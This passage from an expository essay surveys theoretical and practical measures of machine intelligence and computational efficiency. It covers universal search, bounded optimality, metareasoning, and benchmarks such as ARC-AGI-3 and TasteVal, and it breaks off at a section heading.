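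AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, has the highest possible score, but it is also uncomputable. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that any agent a computer can run does badly in some environment. Such an environment can contain a copy of the agent, use it to predict the agent's next action, and reward only a different action. The agent then never earns any reward, while another agent could earn the full reward at every step. Self-modification doesn't help, because the original program determines all the later versions and the environment can simulate them as well. This environment needs a description about as long as the agent's own, so it has very little weight in Legg and Hutter's sum if the agent is complicated.

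#### The agent's own computing

The formula also ignores how much computation the agent uses. A huge table of answers scores the same as a clever program that takes the same actions. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. They treat getting the most intelligence per unit of computation as a separate goal for AI research.

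That is a reasonable way to define intelligence, but universal intelligence measures only quality, and an efficiency measure must also account for resources. Goertzel's formula in the previous section fills this gap by dividing by resources, but it has the problems described there.

### Bringing time into the measure

Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that includes running time. One candidate is Levin's *Kt*, which adds a program's length to the logarithm of its number of steps, much as Alpcan and colleagues did to measure difficulty. The C-Test, a set of letter puzzles by the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo, uses *Kt* to rate its questions. Continuing "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, while continuing "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" has a complexity of 14. Another candidate is the Speed Prior, which gives little weight to environments that are slow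 to compute. Schmidhuber explains in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that everything needing more than about *n* steps has a total probability of roughly 1/*n*.

These changes make the weights computable, but they count only the environment's running time, so the agent can still compute for any length of time without penalty.

Hutter's AIXI*tl* limits the agent instead. The letters stand for a maximum running time of *t* steps per action and a maximum program length of *l* bits. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes how it works:

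1. Before acting, AIXI*tl* goes through all proofs up to a chosen length. It looks for programs within the two limits that predict their own future reward and provably never overestimate it.
2. Before each action, it runs all the programs that passed, of which there may be up to 2ˡ.
3. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest prediction.

Without the proofs, AIXI*tl* could select a useless program that predicted an enormous reward. But AIXI*tl* gets its advantage over programs limited to *t* steps by taking up to 2ˡ times as many steps itself. If *t* is 1,000 and *l* is 50 bits, enough to store about six characters of text, that is up to about 10¹⁸ steps per action, or 36 years at a billion steps a second.

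An evaluator can also put a time limit on the test. In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and the computer scientist David Dowe proposed an anytime intelligence test, which an examiner can stop at any moment and still get a score. The score becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The exercises become harder when the system does well and easier when it does badly, so the same test can suit slow, fast, weak and strong systems.

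Hernández-Orallo (2018) develops the idea of timed trials further in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*. In one of his examples, a dolphin has to choose the panel with fewer dots. An examiner can't count the dolphin's computing steps but can see whether it chooses correctly in time. He uses computing steps only to define a task's difficulty, which is the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing the task, including trying out and checking candidates.

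A deadline is much easier to apply than a count of steps, and it penalises slow computation. However, a faster computer can raise the score without any improvement in the program.

### Levin's universal search

If no method is best for every problem, a designer might still want one that is never much worse than the best. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin found such a method for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It works as follows:

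1. List all possible programs, written in a code in which no program is the beginning of another.
2. Run them all in parallel, and give a program of *l* bits a share of 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. The code guarantees that the shares add up to no more than 1.
3. Whenever a program produces an answer, check it.
4. Stop at the first correct answer.

A real computer can do this in phases. In phase *i*, it runs every program shorter than *i* bits, giving a program of *l* bits 2^(*i*−*l*) steps. It then starts again with twice as much time. A 20-bit program gets 1,024 steps in phase 30, and all the phases through that one take at most about two billion steps in total.

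With true parallel running, according to Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, the search takes no longer than:

2ˡ × (steps the program needs + steps to check its answer)

This holds for every program that solves the problem, so the search automatically benefits from whichever one gives the smallest total. For a solver that needs 1,000 steps, including the check, the limit depends on its length:

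| Length of solver | Total steps | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.05 × 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 1.10 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 1.15 × 10²¹ | 37,000 years |

The multiplier 2ˡ depends on the solver and stays the same as the problem grows, which gives Levin's search a great advantage over trying every answer on large problems. Suppose a 20-bit program finds an *n*-bit answer in *n*² steps. For a 20-bit answer, trying all of the roughly one million possible answers is about 400 times as fast as Levin's search. The two methods take about the same time at about 30 bits. At a billion steps a second, Levin's search would find a 100-bit answer in about 10 seconds, while trying every answer would take about 40 trillion years.

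Useful programs are much longer than 20 bits, however. Schmidhuber puts the typical slowdown of Levin's search at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

#### Shortening the solver by learning

The length of a solver depends on the programming language. If the language already contains a good routine for sorting addresses, a route planner can call it with a few bits. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, use this dependence to explain what training contributes to AI agents built on language models. An untrained system could in principle solve any task with checkable answers by brute force, so training can only save time on such tasks. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speedup equals the information that the training data share with the solution. If training lets a system describe a 40-bit solver in 20 bits, the search in the table shrinks from 13 days to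 one second.

The source of the data also limits the saving. If a 30-bit program can generate data of the same kind, training on the data can speed up the search by at most a factor of about 2³⁰, however much data there is.

Achille and Soatto warn that with enough computing, a model can get high scores by brute force without learning anything it could use elsewhere. They therefore recommend measuring success per unit of time or computing. That ratio leaves out the computing used in the training that saved 20 bits on each search.

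### Hutter's fastest and shortest algorithm

Levin's search is a poor choice when checking an answer is slow. Hutter's example is multiplying two large tables of numbers, where the obvious way to check a result is to do the multiplication again. His own algorithm replaces the checking of answers with proofs about programs. It starts from an exact specification of the problem and runs three processes at once:

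- A tenth of the time goes to generating all possible proofs, from short to long. Whenever one proves that some program meets the specification and finishes within a certain time limit, the algorithm adds that program to a list.
- Another tenth goes to calculating the time limits of the listed programs for the current input.
- The remaining eight tenths go to running the program with the lowest limit found so far. The algorithm runs it for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each time switches to a better program if one has turned up.

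For an input *x*, and for any program with a provable time limit *t*(*x*), the total time is at most:

5 · *t*(*x*) + *d* · (time to calculate *t*(*x*)) + *c*

The numbers *d* and *c* depend on the program but not on the input. Time limits are often quick to calculate, so the first term dominates for large inputs. Hutter's algorithm then takes at most five times as long as the fastest program with a proof. This includes programs that nobody has discovered yet, such as a much faster way to multiply tables, if one exists.

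He also proves that this speed doesn't require a long program. The algorithm consists of a fixed amount of code plus the specification, so using the shortest equivalent specification gives a program that is among the fastest and, to within a fixed number of bits, the shortest.

The additive constant *c* covers the search for the proof. According to Hutter's analysis, it is roughly 40 · 2^(*m*+1) · *m*² for a proof of *m* bits, times another constant. Even if that other constant is 1, a 100-bit proof gives about 10³⁶ steps, or 3 × 10¹⁹ years at a billion steps a second. A proof about a real program would be far longer than 100 bits. The factor *d* also grows exponentially, with the combined length of the program and its time limit.

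The algorithm can keep the proofs it has found, so it needs to do this search only once for each problem specification. The break-even rule from earlier therefore applies, with *c* as the computation done up front. If the new program saved an hour of computing on every run, the parcel company would recover 10³⁶ steps after about 3 × 10²³ runs. Hutter warns that mathematical notation that ignores constants can be severely misleading, since it treats 10⁴² like any other constant. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, covered in a later section, is meant to reduce such constants by rewriting itself.

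### Problems with no fastest program

Hutter's guarantee covers only programs with proofs. This restriction is essential because some problems have no fastest program, as the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967. Blum's speed-up theorem states that for any computable amount of speed-up, such as a reduction from 2ᵀ steps to *T*, there is a problem for which every correct program can be replaced by another correct program that is faster by at least that amount on all but a finite number of inputs. The faster program can be replaced in the same way, and so on without end.

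An imaginary, endless sequence of programs illustrates how this can happen. For an input of size *n*, the first program takes a number of steps equal to a tower of *n* twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). Each program after that has a tower with one two fewer than the program before it. For an input of size 5, the first three programs take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, 65,536 and 16 steps. Later programs need larger inputs to show their advantage.

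A problem like this has no most efficient program. If a self-modifying system's goal were to become the fastest possible solver, every version would have a faster successor. The system also couldn't work through the sequence of faster programs mechanically because, as Hutter notes, no program can generate that sequence.

Mathematicians construct such problems deliberately, and nothing suggests that route planning is one of them. The difficulty also disappears when everything is finite. A machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs, so if the company fixes the machine, the budget, the tasks and their weights, at least one program has the best score. "Maximally efficient" therefore makes sense relative to these choices, even where it has no meaning for a problem in general.

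### Guarantees up to a constant

Levin's and Hutter's results each guarantee that a single procedure is slower than any other in a very large class by at most a fixed factor or a fixed delay, however large the problem becomes. A designer who ignores constants therefore has little left to improve. The next section covers asymptotic bounded optimality, a standard that also allows a constant factor, but in the speed of the machine.

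For a system with a finite budget, the constants usually matter most. A delivery planner that sat idle for 10³⁶ steps before running the best possible algorithm would never deliver a parcel, but it would meet the same kind of guarantee as Hutter's.

With a budget of 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵, Levin's search is certain to find any solver whose length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its steps, including the check, is at most 50. For example, it would find a 40-bit solver that takes a thousand steps or a 20-bit solver that takes a billion. If the swapping planner is a kilobyte of code, it is about 8,000 bits long, which is far over the limit. The guarantee is therefore no reason for the company to replace the planner with a universal search, even one that is optimal up to a constant.

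## Finding the best program for a limited machine

Russell and Subramanian think AI research should aim for the best program for a given machine and environment. They say such a program has bounded optimality, a standard they reach by criticizing three older standards of rationality.

### Four standards of rationality

A perfectly rational system always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. No real system can do this in a complicated environment, because working out the best action takes time and the situation changes in the meantime.

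A calculatively rational system eventually produces the action that would have been best when it started calculating. The chess program that takes 10⁵⁰ times too long meets this standard. Russell and Subramanian write that AI researchers have usually designed systems this way and then tried to speed them up. They suspect, but cannot prove, that such designs are poor starting points.

A metalevel rational system also chooses which calculations to do. For each decision, it carries out the sequence of calculations that leads to the best result, allowing for the time they take. But choosing the sequence requires calculation too, and is often harder than solving the original problem.

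A bounded-optimal system runs the program that does best overall on its machine across the situations it will meet. That program may still make bad decisions in some of them.

For the driver waiting at the kerb, a perfectly rational planner would give the best route instantly, and a calculatively rational one might give the same route an hour later. A metalevel rational planner would search the right places for exactly the right number of seconds, without spending any time working out which places to search. The bounded-optimal planner is the real program that saves the most kilometres on average over all such cancellations.

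### Defining the best program

Russell and Subramanian's definition uses four terms:

- The environment is a set of states, with rules for how actions change the state and what the system can observe.
- The agent function gives the system's action at each moment for every possible sequence of observations. While the system is still calculating, its action may be to do nothing.
- The machine runs a program one time step after another. Only a finite number of programs fit on it.
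- The program, running on the machine, produces an agent function.

The designer also supplies a utility function, which scores the whole history of the environment. The program doesn't have to contain this function. If *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the expected utility when machine *M* runs program *l* in a set of environments *E*, with a probability for each, then the bounded-optimal program is:

*l*_opt = the program *l*, among those that *M* can run, with the highest *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

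Perfect rationality instead picks the best of all agent functions, including many that no program on the machine could produce. In tournament chess, for example, a program that searches every line of play to the end would find the best move given enough time, but its agent function would be terrible because it would run out of time before it finished searching.

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results against a given group of chess grandmasters. Bounded optimality is therefore always achievable in principle, unlike perfect rationality.

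This definition needs no separate rule for combining quality with computing time. A slow program scores badly because its answers arrive late, and a program that needs too much memory is excluded because it can't run on the machine. Other resources, such as electricity, count only if the designer includes them in the utility function. Otherwise, a program that wastes them can still be bounded optimal.

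### Sorting letters before the next one arrives

Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for a simulated machine that sorts mail. The machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has to finish before the next letter arrives, and the arrival time isn't known in advance. It can use several neural networks, and the ones that take longer are more accurate. When it receives a signal that the next letter is coming, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished.

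With a known deadline, the best program is the single most accurate network that finishes in time. With no deadline but a fixed penalty for each second, it is the single network with the highest accuracy after subtracting its time penalty. With an uncertain deadline, running several networks in sequence can be better.

Suppose a fast network takes 2 seconds and is right half the time, and a slow one takes 6 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and an unread letter scores nothing.

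| Program | Share of letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Fast network only | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Slow network only | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Fast, then slow | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.48 |

The sequence produces the fast network's answer after 2 seconds and the slow network's after 8. Running the fast network first delays the slow one, but the delay is worthwhile here because the next letter often arrives early.

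The simulation used 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian prove that at least one optimal sequence runs its networks in order of increasing accuracy, which leaves about a trillion ways to choose which networks to include. Their algorithm finds the best sequence in about a million steps by building long sequences from the best short ones. At the most productive setting, about six letters a minute, this sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when the letters arrived less regularly.

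The designer can learn the networks from examples, at some loss. Suppose each learned network is within 0.02 of the best possible for its running time, and each estimate of a network's accuracy is within 0.01 of the truth. The finished program is then at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 below the optimum. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may underrate the best sequence and overrate the one chosen instead.

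### Asymptotic bounded optimality

A small change to the machine can change which program is best, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that:

*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*) for every program *l*′ and every *n* above *n*₀

Here *n* measures an environment's complexity, *V*\* is the program's lowest score in any environment of that complexity, and *kM* is the same machine running *k* times as fast. In other words, the program needs only a faster machine to match any rival in sufficiently complex environments. Another version of the definition gives the machine *k* times as much memory instead.

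Complexity theorists usually allow the program *k* times as long to run, but that wouldn't work here because these programs determine their own running times, and a late answer may be worthless. When a task only requires a correct answer, and sooner is always better, the new definition selects the same programs as the usual one.

#### One program for every deadline

A designer who knows nothing about the deadline can still build a program that meets this looser standard. This universal program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far.

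On a machine four times as fast, the universal program is always at least as good as a program designed for the actual deadline. The hardest case is a deadline just after a power of two, say just over 4 seconds. A program designed for that deadline might do something that the 4-second program can't, so the universal program must finish its 8-second program to be sure of matching it. This takes up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds on the original machine and 3.75 seconds on the faster one, which is within the deadline. If the component programs are only asymptotically optimal, the required speedup is four times the largest of their constants.

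The universal program also needs a way to determine when to stop. If there is a deadline, a signal that it has arrived is enough. If each second of delay instead reduces the value of the result, the designer has to specify what quality is good enough, because the right stopping time depends on the size of that reduction.

A factor of four is tiny compared with the slowdown of Levin's search in the previous section. But it is a large penalty for not knowing the deadline if the company can estimate arrival times, since choosing the sequence to suit those times gained 7% on the mail sorter with no new hardware.

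### The cost of deciding how to think

Good's 1971 standard, type II rationality, takes into account the resources that deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian point out that it does not specify what the system should choose among. If the system has to find the best deliberation for each decision, it faces the problem of metalevel rationality. A type II chess program would examine only the positions that lead it to the best move within the time limit, but identifying those positions could take longer than examining them. Russell and Subramanian allow that Good may have meant a choice among whole designs, in which case his idea is close to theirs.

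Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* shows that it can be hard even with perfect information. In its delivery example, the best plan for five hours divides them between two fleets and saves 2.5 units of cost. The best plan for six hours spends them all on a third fleet and saves 4 units, so the company can't find it by adding an hour to the five-hour plan.

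The paper proves that dividing time this way is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This holds even if the company can predict exactly how much any amount of computing will save each fleet. The problem becomes easy if every extra hour on a fleet helps less than the hour before. Real planners often don't improve this way. They may need time to set up, or they may run out of useful swaps between two stops and then improve again by rearranging three.

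Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, consider a Mars rover planning its next move while a sandstorm approaches. They treat thinking as one of the rover's possible actions. While the rover thinks, it uses power and the storm gets closer. They prove that finding the best times to think is at most polynomially harder than the rover's original planning problem.

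The extra work is still too much to ignore. The method in the proof runs the planning algorithm to the end to see how it would progress, so the rover would have to solve the whole problem to find out whether solving it was worthwhile. The rover would also face the regress of metareasoning, in which it must decide how much time to spend on metareasoning, then how much time to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

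### Why checking can make a solution worse

*The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 1988) shows that no search of the usual kind can guarantee the best possible solution after accounting for the resources used to find it. Satisficing is Simon's word for accepting a solution that is good enough.

Suppose a route has ten steps and is worth 100 points, and the planner loses 1 point for each step it examines. The best possible result is a net 90 points, which the planner gets by examining only those ten steps. But a planner that has examined nothing else can't rule out a better route. If it examines 30 other steps to make sure, it ends up with the same route but a net 60 points, so the check itself prevents the best possible result. This assumes that the planner can learn where a step leads only by examining it.

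The philosopher Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, reaches a similar result for a person at a fork in the road. The person can go left, go right, or calculate which is better first. Calculating also ends in going left or right, but it takes time and effort. Its expected utility is therefore an average of those of the two direct options, minus the utility lost to that time and effort, so at least one direct option must be better. Decision theory then seems to imply that nobody should ever do a calculation that takes time or effort.

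Schwarz considers the reply that people must choose how to decide before they choose a direction. He doubts it, because choosing a method seems to require a method for choosing methods, and if that series can stop somewhere, it could have stopped at simply going left. He also points out that standard decision theory assumes agents already know everything that follows from their beliefs, so they know the result of the calculation and have no reason to do it. The puzzle shows that the theory needs a different model for agents who have to work things out.

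#### Judging programs instead of decisions

Bounded optimality is such a model. Suppose a planner meets many forks, and each direction is faster half the time. Taking the faster direction saves 10 minutes, and taking the slower one saves nothing. The planner can use its map to calculate which direction is faster, which takes 1 minute. A program that always goes left or always goes right saves an average of 5 minutes per fork, while a program that calculates saves 9. Taking the faster direction without calculating would save 10 minutes at any particular fork, but no program can do that at every fork.

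The comparison also removes the paradox of checking. The bounded-optimal program only has to do better on average than the other programs, so it doesn't have to prove that its answer, or its own design, is the best. It also doesn't have to justify each calculation with another one, so the regress stops at whatever rule the program contains.

Hansson and Mayer make the same point with the example of a general who needs a battle plan. One colonel can produce a brilliant plan in three days, and another can produce a riskier one in three hours. If the general already had both plans, he would choose the brilliant one. But he has to choose between the colonels, and if the battle is soon, he should choose the quick one.

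They also report a small test of choosing a method in advance. A search program for a sliding-tile puzzle could look different numbers of moves ahead. The user regarded a 20-move solution found in 8 minutes as about equal to a 93-move solution found in 4. A second system used a model of the program's performance to choose how many moves to look ahead. It picked the best number 88.3% of the time, and even its worst choices lost less than 0.1% of the available utility, though it had only this one setting to choose.

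The designer still has to find a good program, and the break-even rule for components applies to that search too.

### When to stop thinking

A program can handle much of this with a simple rule. It should keep calculating if the value of computation is positive and act if it is not. This value is the expected improvement in its decision from a calculation, minus the utility lost by doing that calculation.

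For an anytime algorithm with smoothly diminishing returns, this means stopping when the rate at which quality improves falls to the rate at which delay reduces the result's value. Suppose quality after time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*) and each unit of time reduces the value by 0.1. Quality rises at a rate of e^(−*t*), which falls to 0.1 at *t* = ln 10, so the algorithm should stop at about 2.30.

| Stop at | Quality | Cost of time | Net value |
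|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Zilberstein argues in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* that a robot needs the right amount of thinking and that more can be harmful, because a program that always waited for a nearly perfect answer would lose everything it gained.

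A calculation has no value if it can't change the decision. In another example from *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, a robot can dig at one of three sites. The first has a 1 in 8 chance of holding gold worth 5, the second a 1 in 2 chance of holding silver worth 3, and the third a 1 in 2 chance of holding copper worth 2. Staying put is worth 1. The robot has time to test for silver and then for one of the other metals.

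The best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot should test for gold next, since copper is worth less than silver. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. This plan is worth 2.28 on average, compared with 1.5 for digging at the silver site without any tests. Finding the best first test becomes NP-hard when there are many sites, even if each test is very simple.

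#### Looking one step ahead

Lin and colleagues avoid the regress by assuming, at each step, that the rover will think at most once more and then follow its plan. The rover repeats the estimate after every step, so it can still think for a long time. They found that the method worked well in simulations where choosing the right time to think could make a large difference.

The shortcut fails when progress comes after a delay. Suppose quality is 0.5 after one unit of time, still 0.5 after two and 0.9 after three, and each unit reduces net value by 0.1. A program that looks one step ahead stops after one unit with a net value of 0.4, because the second unit would not improve quality. Continuing to the third would have given it 0.6. The exhaustive route planner, which has no answer until the end of the hour, would never start under this rule.

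A designer can reduce the problem by recording how an algorithm usually progresses and looking several steps ahead. A program can also check its own progress as it runs. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* describes a way to do this that accounts for how much the algorithm's performance varies and how the value of a solution changes with time. Checking is most useful when progress is hard to predict. Sunehag includes selecting computations in an agent's total work, so his account includes these checks too.

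### Charging for information

The stopping rule needs a performance profile. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, instead penalise a decision-maker for how far its choices differ from those it would have made without thinking. They assume that the penalty for making an event certain depends only on the event's probability, is larger for rarer events, and adds up over successive steps. Only a logarithm meets all three conditions. The penalty for a decision is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final choice probabilities and the initial ones, which Garrabrant's measure of optimisation also uses.

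The decision-maker picks the probabilities *p* that maximize:

Σ *p*(*x*) *U*(*x*) − (1/*β*) Σ *p*(*x*) ln[*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)]

*U* is the utility of each option, *p*₀ gives the initial probabilities, and 1/*β* is the utility subtracted for each nat of information (about 1.44 bits). In the solution, *p*(*x*) is proportional to *p*₀(*x*) · e^(*βU*(*x*)).

Suppose the decision-maker has two options, worth 1 and 0, and starts with no preference between them. If each nat of information it uses reduces its payoff by 1, it chooses the better option with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73.

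| Chance of choosing the better option | Expected utility | Cost of information | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

At this penalty for thinking, reaching certainty would lose more value than it gained. If the penalty fell to 0.1, the decision-maker would choose the better option more than 99.99% of the time, for a net value of 0.93. At a penalty of 10, it would hardly think and would be right 52% of the time.

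Ortega and Braun also see a danger of regress. If a limited decision-maker had to work out the best use of its limited resources, it would face a harder problem than an unlimited one would. They propose that it doesn't reason about its limits and just searches until its resources run out. An observer can then describe the results with the formula. In one of their examples, someone draws numbers between 1 and 10 from an urn and keeps the highest, with a penalty of 0.02 per draw. To follow the best plan, the person only needs to know when to stop, which is after about 35 draws. The highest number then averages about 9.3.

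The formula neatly describes imperfect choice, but its information term is a poor guide to computing time. If every candidate is equally likely at the start, finding the one right answer among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ requires 693 nats of information for both the subtraction and the satisfiability problem described earlier, although the second may take far more computation. Ortega and Braun leave the connection with running time and memory to future work.

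### Agents that learn to save computation

A system can also learn from experience when to think, without a model of its own performance. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues tested this on Atari video games in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025). The ordinary agent, a neural network called DQN, chooses an action 12 times a second. The modified agent also chooses how long to repeat each action, so it can make as few as 1.5 decisions a second. It loses some reward for each decision.

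The penalty for each decision was the average reward that a trained ordinary agent earns per decision, so an agent that kept playing in the ordinary way would end up with a net reward of zero. The modified agent learned to make an average of 3.6 decisions a second, and it scored higher than the ordinary agent on 75% of 46 games.

It also learned when decisions matter. In *Pong*, a table-tennis game, it usually made more decisions as the ball approached its paddle and fewer after hitting it. In *Breakout*, where the player clears a wall of blocks with a ball, it made fewer decisions while the ball was trapped behind the wall. Early in training on that game, it halved its decision rate because thinking gained little while it played badly, then raised the rate again as its play improved.

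In a further test on three games, Orenstein and colleagues varied the penalty for each decision from a tenth to ten times its original value. The agents made fewer decisions when the penalty was higher. This hardly affected the score in *Pong*, but high penalties led to lower scores in *Breakout* and *Asterix*, a game of collecting objects.

The higher scores are weaker evidence than the savings. Both agents trained for 40 million decisions, but the modified agent saw far more of the games because it decided less often. In *Freeway* it saw about 1.3 billion frames, while the ordinary agent saw 200 million. This extra experience may explain the higher scores, although the games with the largest savings generally weren't those with the largest gains in score, which counts somewhat against that explanation. A simpler agent that always made 4 decisions a second saved nearly as much computing,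 though the modified agent beat it on 61% of 44 games. Much of the benefit may therefore come from deciding less often rather than from choosing the right moments.

#### Language models

How long a language model should reason is a similar choice. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that reasoning models fail to ration computing across questions. Training can shorten individual answers. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), one training method cut a small model's average answer from 6,210 tokens to 3,735 while raising its accuracy on the Minerva benchmark from 30.1% to 33.8%.

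*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly decides what work to do next. At the main budget settings, it did better than direct control in every matched comparison, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. This was partly because it used more of its budget, so the result shows better use of a fixed budget, not a need for less computing. The paper adds that as runs get longer, deciding what to do becomes work in its own right. Developers will have to include this work, which is the first step of the regress, in the agent's budget.

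### From the definition to an actual program

Bounded optimality defines the best program for a given machine but rarely provides a way to find it. Russell and Subramanian could find the best mail sorter because they considered only sequences of ready-made networks whose speed and accuracy they knew. Nobody knows which of the programs that fit in 8 megabytes plays the best chess. Levin's search can't find that program because the search needs a quick way to check each answer, and there is no quick way to check that a program is better than all the others.

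The best program may also be hard to recognise. Russell and Subramanian cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who considered how a philosophy department should select its PhD students and concluded that the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating. They expect the details of the best programs for limited machines to be similarly obscure, and they expect designers to find them largely through learning.

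The best program can also change over time. The best route planner for last year's orders may not be the best for this year's. If a program learns as it runs, its machine may be too small to hold one design that works well throughout its life. Russell and Subramanian suggest that such a program would have to plan for a shorter period and rewrite itself as it became obsolete.

The definition is more useful for comparing programs than for finding the best one. A designer who can estimate *V* for any two programs on the same machine and tasks can choose between them without knowing how far either is from the optimum.

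## Measuring the efficiency of current AI systems

An evaluator comparing two AI systems can rarely count every resource they use. The main measurements from 2025 and 2026 each count one resource carefully: moves in a game, hours of experiments, tokens, or the computing used for training. A system can score well on any of them by using a lot of something the evaluator didn't count.

### Moves in unfamiliar games

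In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this standard, being good at one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because even a slow learner can become skilled with enough practice. Sunehag points out that Chollet's measure concerns the resources needed to acquire a capability, while a performance profile describes the resources needed to use one.

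Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests from puzzles the test-taker hasn't seen before. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes its newest test, a set of turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. A player has at most seven kinds of action and gets no instructions, so it has to discover what the actions do and how to win. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

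The foundation considered several resources that an intelligent player might save, including data, time, computation and risk, and chose the number of actions to represent them all. A player that tries moves blindly needs many actions, and each extra action is another chance to lose progress. Counting actions also allows a direct comparison between people and machines, since nobody can count a person's computing steps.

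Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation considers a game for the test only if at least two of them finish it. For each level, it ranks the people who completed that level by how few actions they used. The baseline is the upper-median player, such as the third of five. A system that needs at least as many actions as the baseline scores:

level score = (baseline actions / system's actions)²

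A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that beats the baseline gets a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. The score for a game can't exceed the total weight of the levels completed.

The foundation squares the ratio to separate near-human play from much less efficient play, which can change a ranking. Suppose one system matches the baseline on the first three of five levels then gets stuck, while another completes all five with twice the baseline's actions. The first scores 40% and the second 25%. Without the squaring, the second would score 50% and rank higher.

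#### Free thinking between moves

Reasoning steps, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count as actions. The no-free-lunch theorem similarly doesn't count computation between tests. A system could therefore think for an hour before each move and still be rated as efficient as a person who finished the game in eight minutes.

To address this, the foundation plots each system's score against the dollar cost of the run. Readers can then see whether one system dominates another on score and cost.

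Cost also affects the scores. Testing a model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars if the model reasons at length, so the foundation stops a system on any level where it has used five times the human median number of actions. The system then gets nothing for that level, though it might have earned up to 4% by continuing. The loss is negligible for a strong player, and the foundation calls it negligible in general, but a system that needed six times the median on the first level of every five-level game would lose about 0.2 percentage points, as much as some models scored in total when the test came out.

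#### Launch scores and what can raise them

At launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%.

The software around a model, often called a harness, can affect scores far more than the differences between these four models. In the foundation's early trials, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that people who know some of the games can build their own strategies into a harness. For its official ranking, it therefore gives every model the same short prompt and no tools.

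Training raises a similar problem, because a laboratory could train a model on thousands of games like those in the test, and none of that practice would count as actions. Gemini 3 Deep Think, working on a puzzle from an earlier ARC test, used the correct code numbers for the colours although the prompt didn't mention them. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model had trained on plenty of ARC data. To limit the effect of such training, the foundation keeps 110 of its 135 games private and makes them different from the public ones. But the score still measures how quickly a trained model learns a new game and leaves out the resources used to train it.

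### Hours of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) counts only the computing used for experiments. It is meant to measure research taste, specifically skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data and modelling human preferences.

The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Opus 4.8, so a Researcher gains nothing from being a better programmer. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia chip, and last up to 120 hours.

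Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the Researcher's job under the same limits and with the same Coder. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, and they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt is the baseline for that task.

#### What 2.3 times as efficient means

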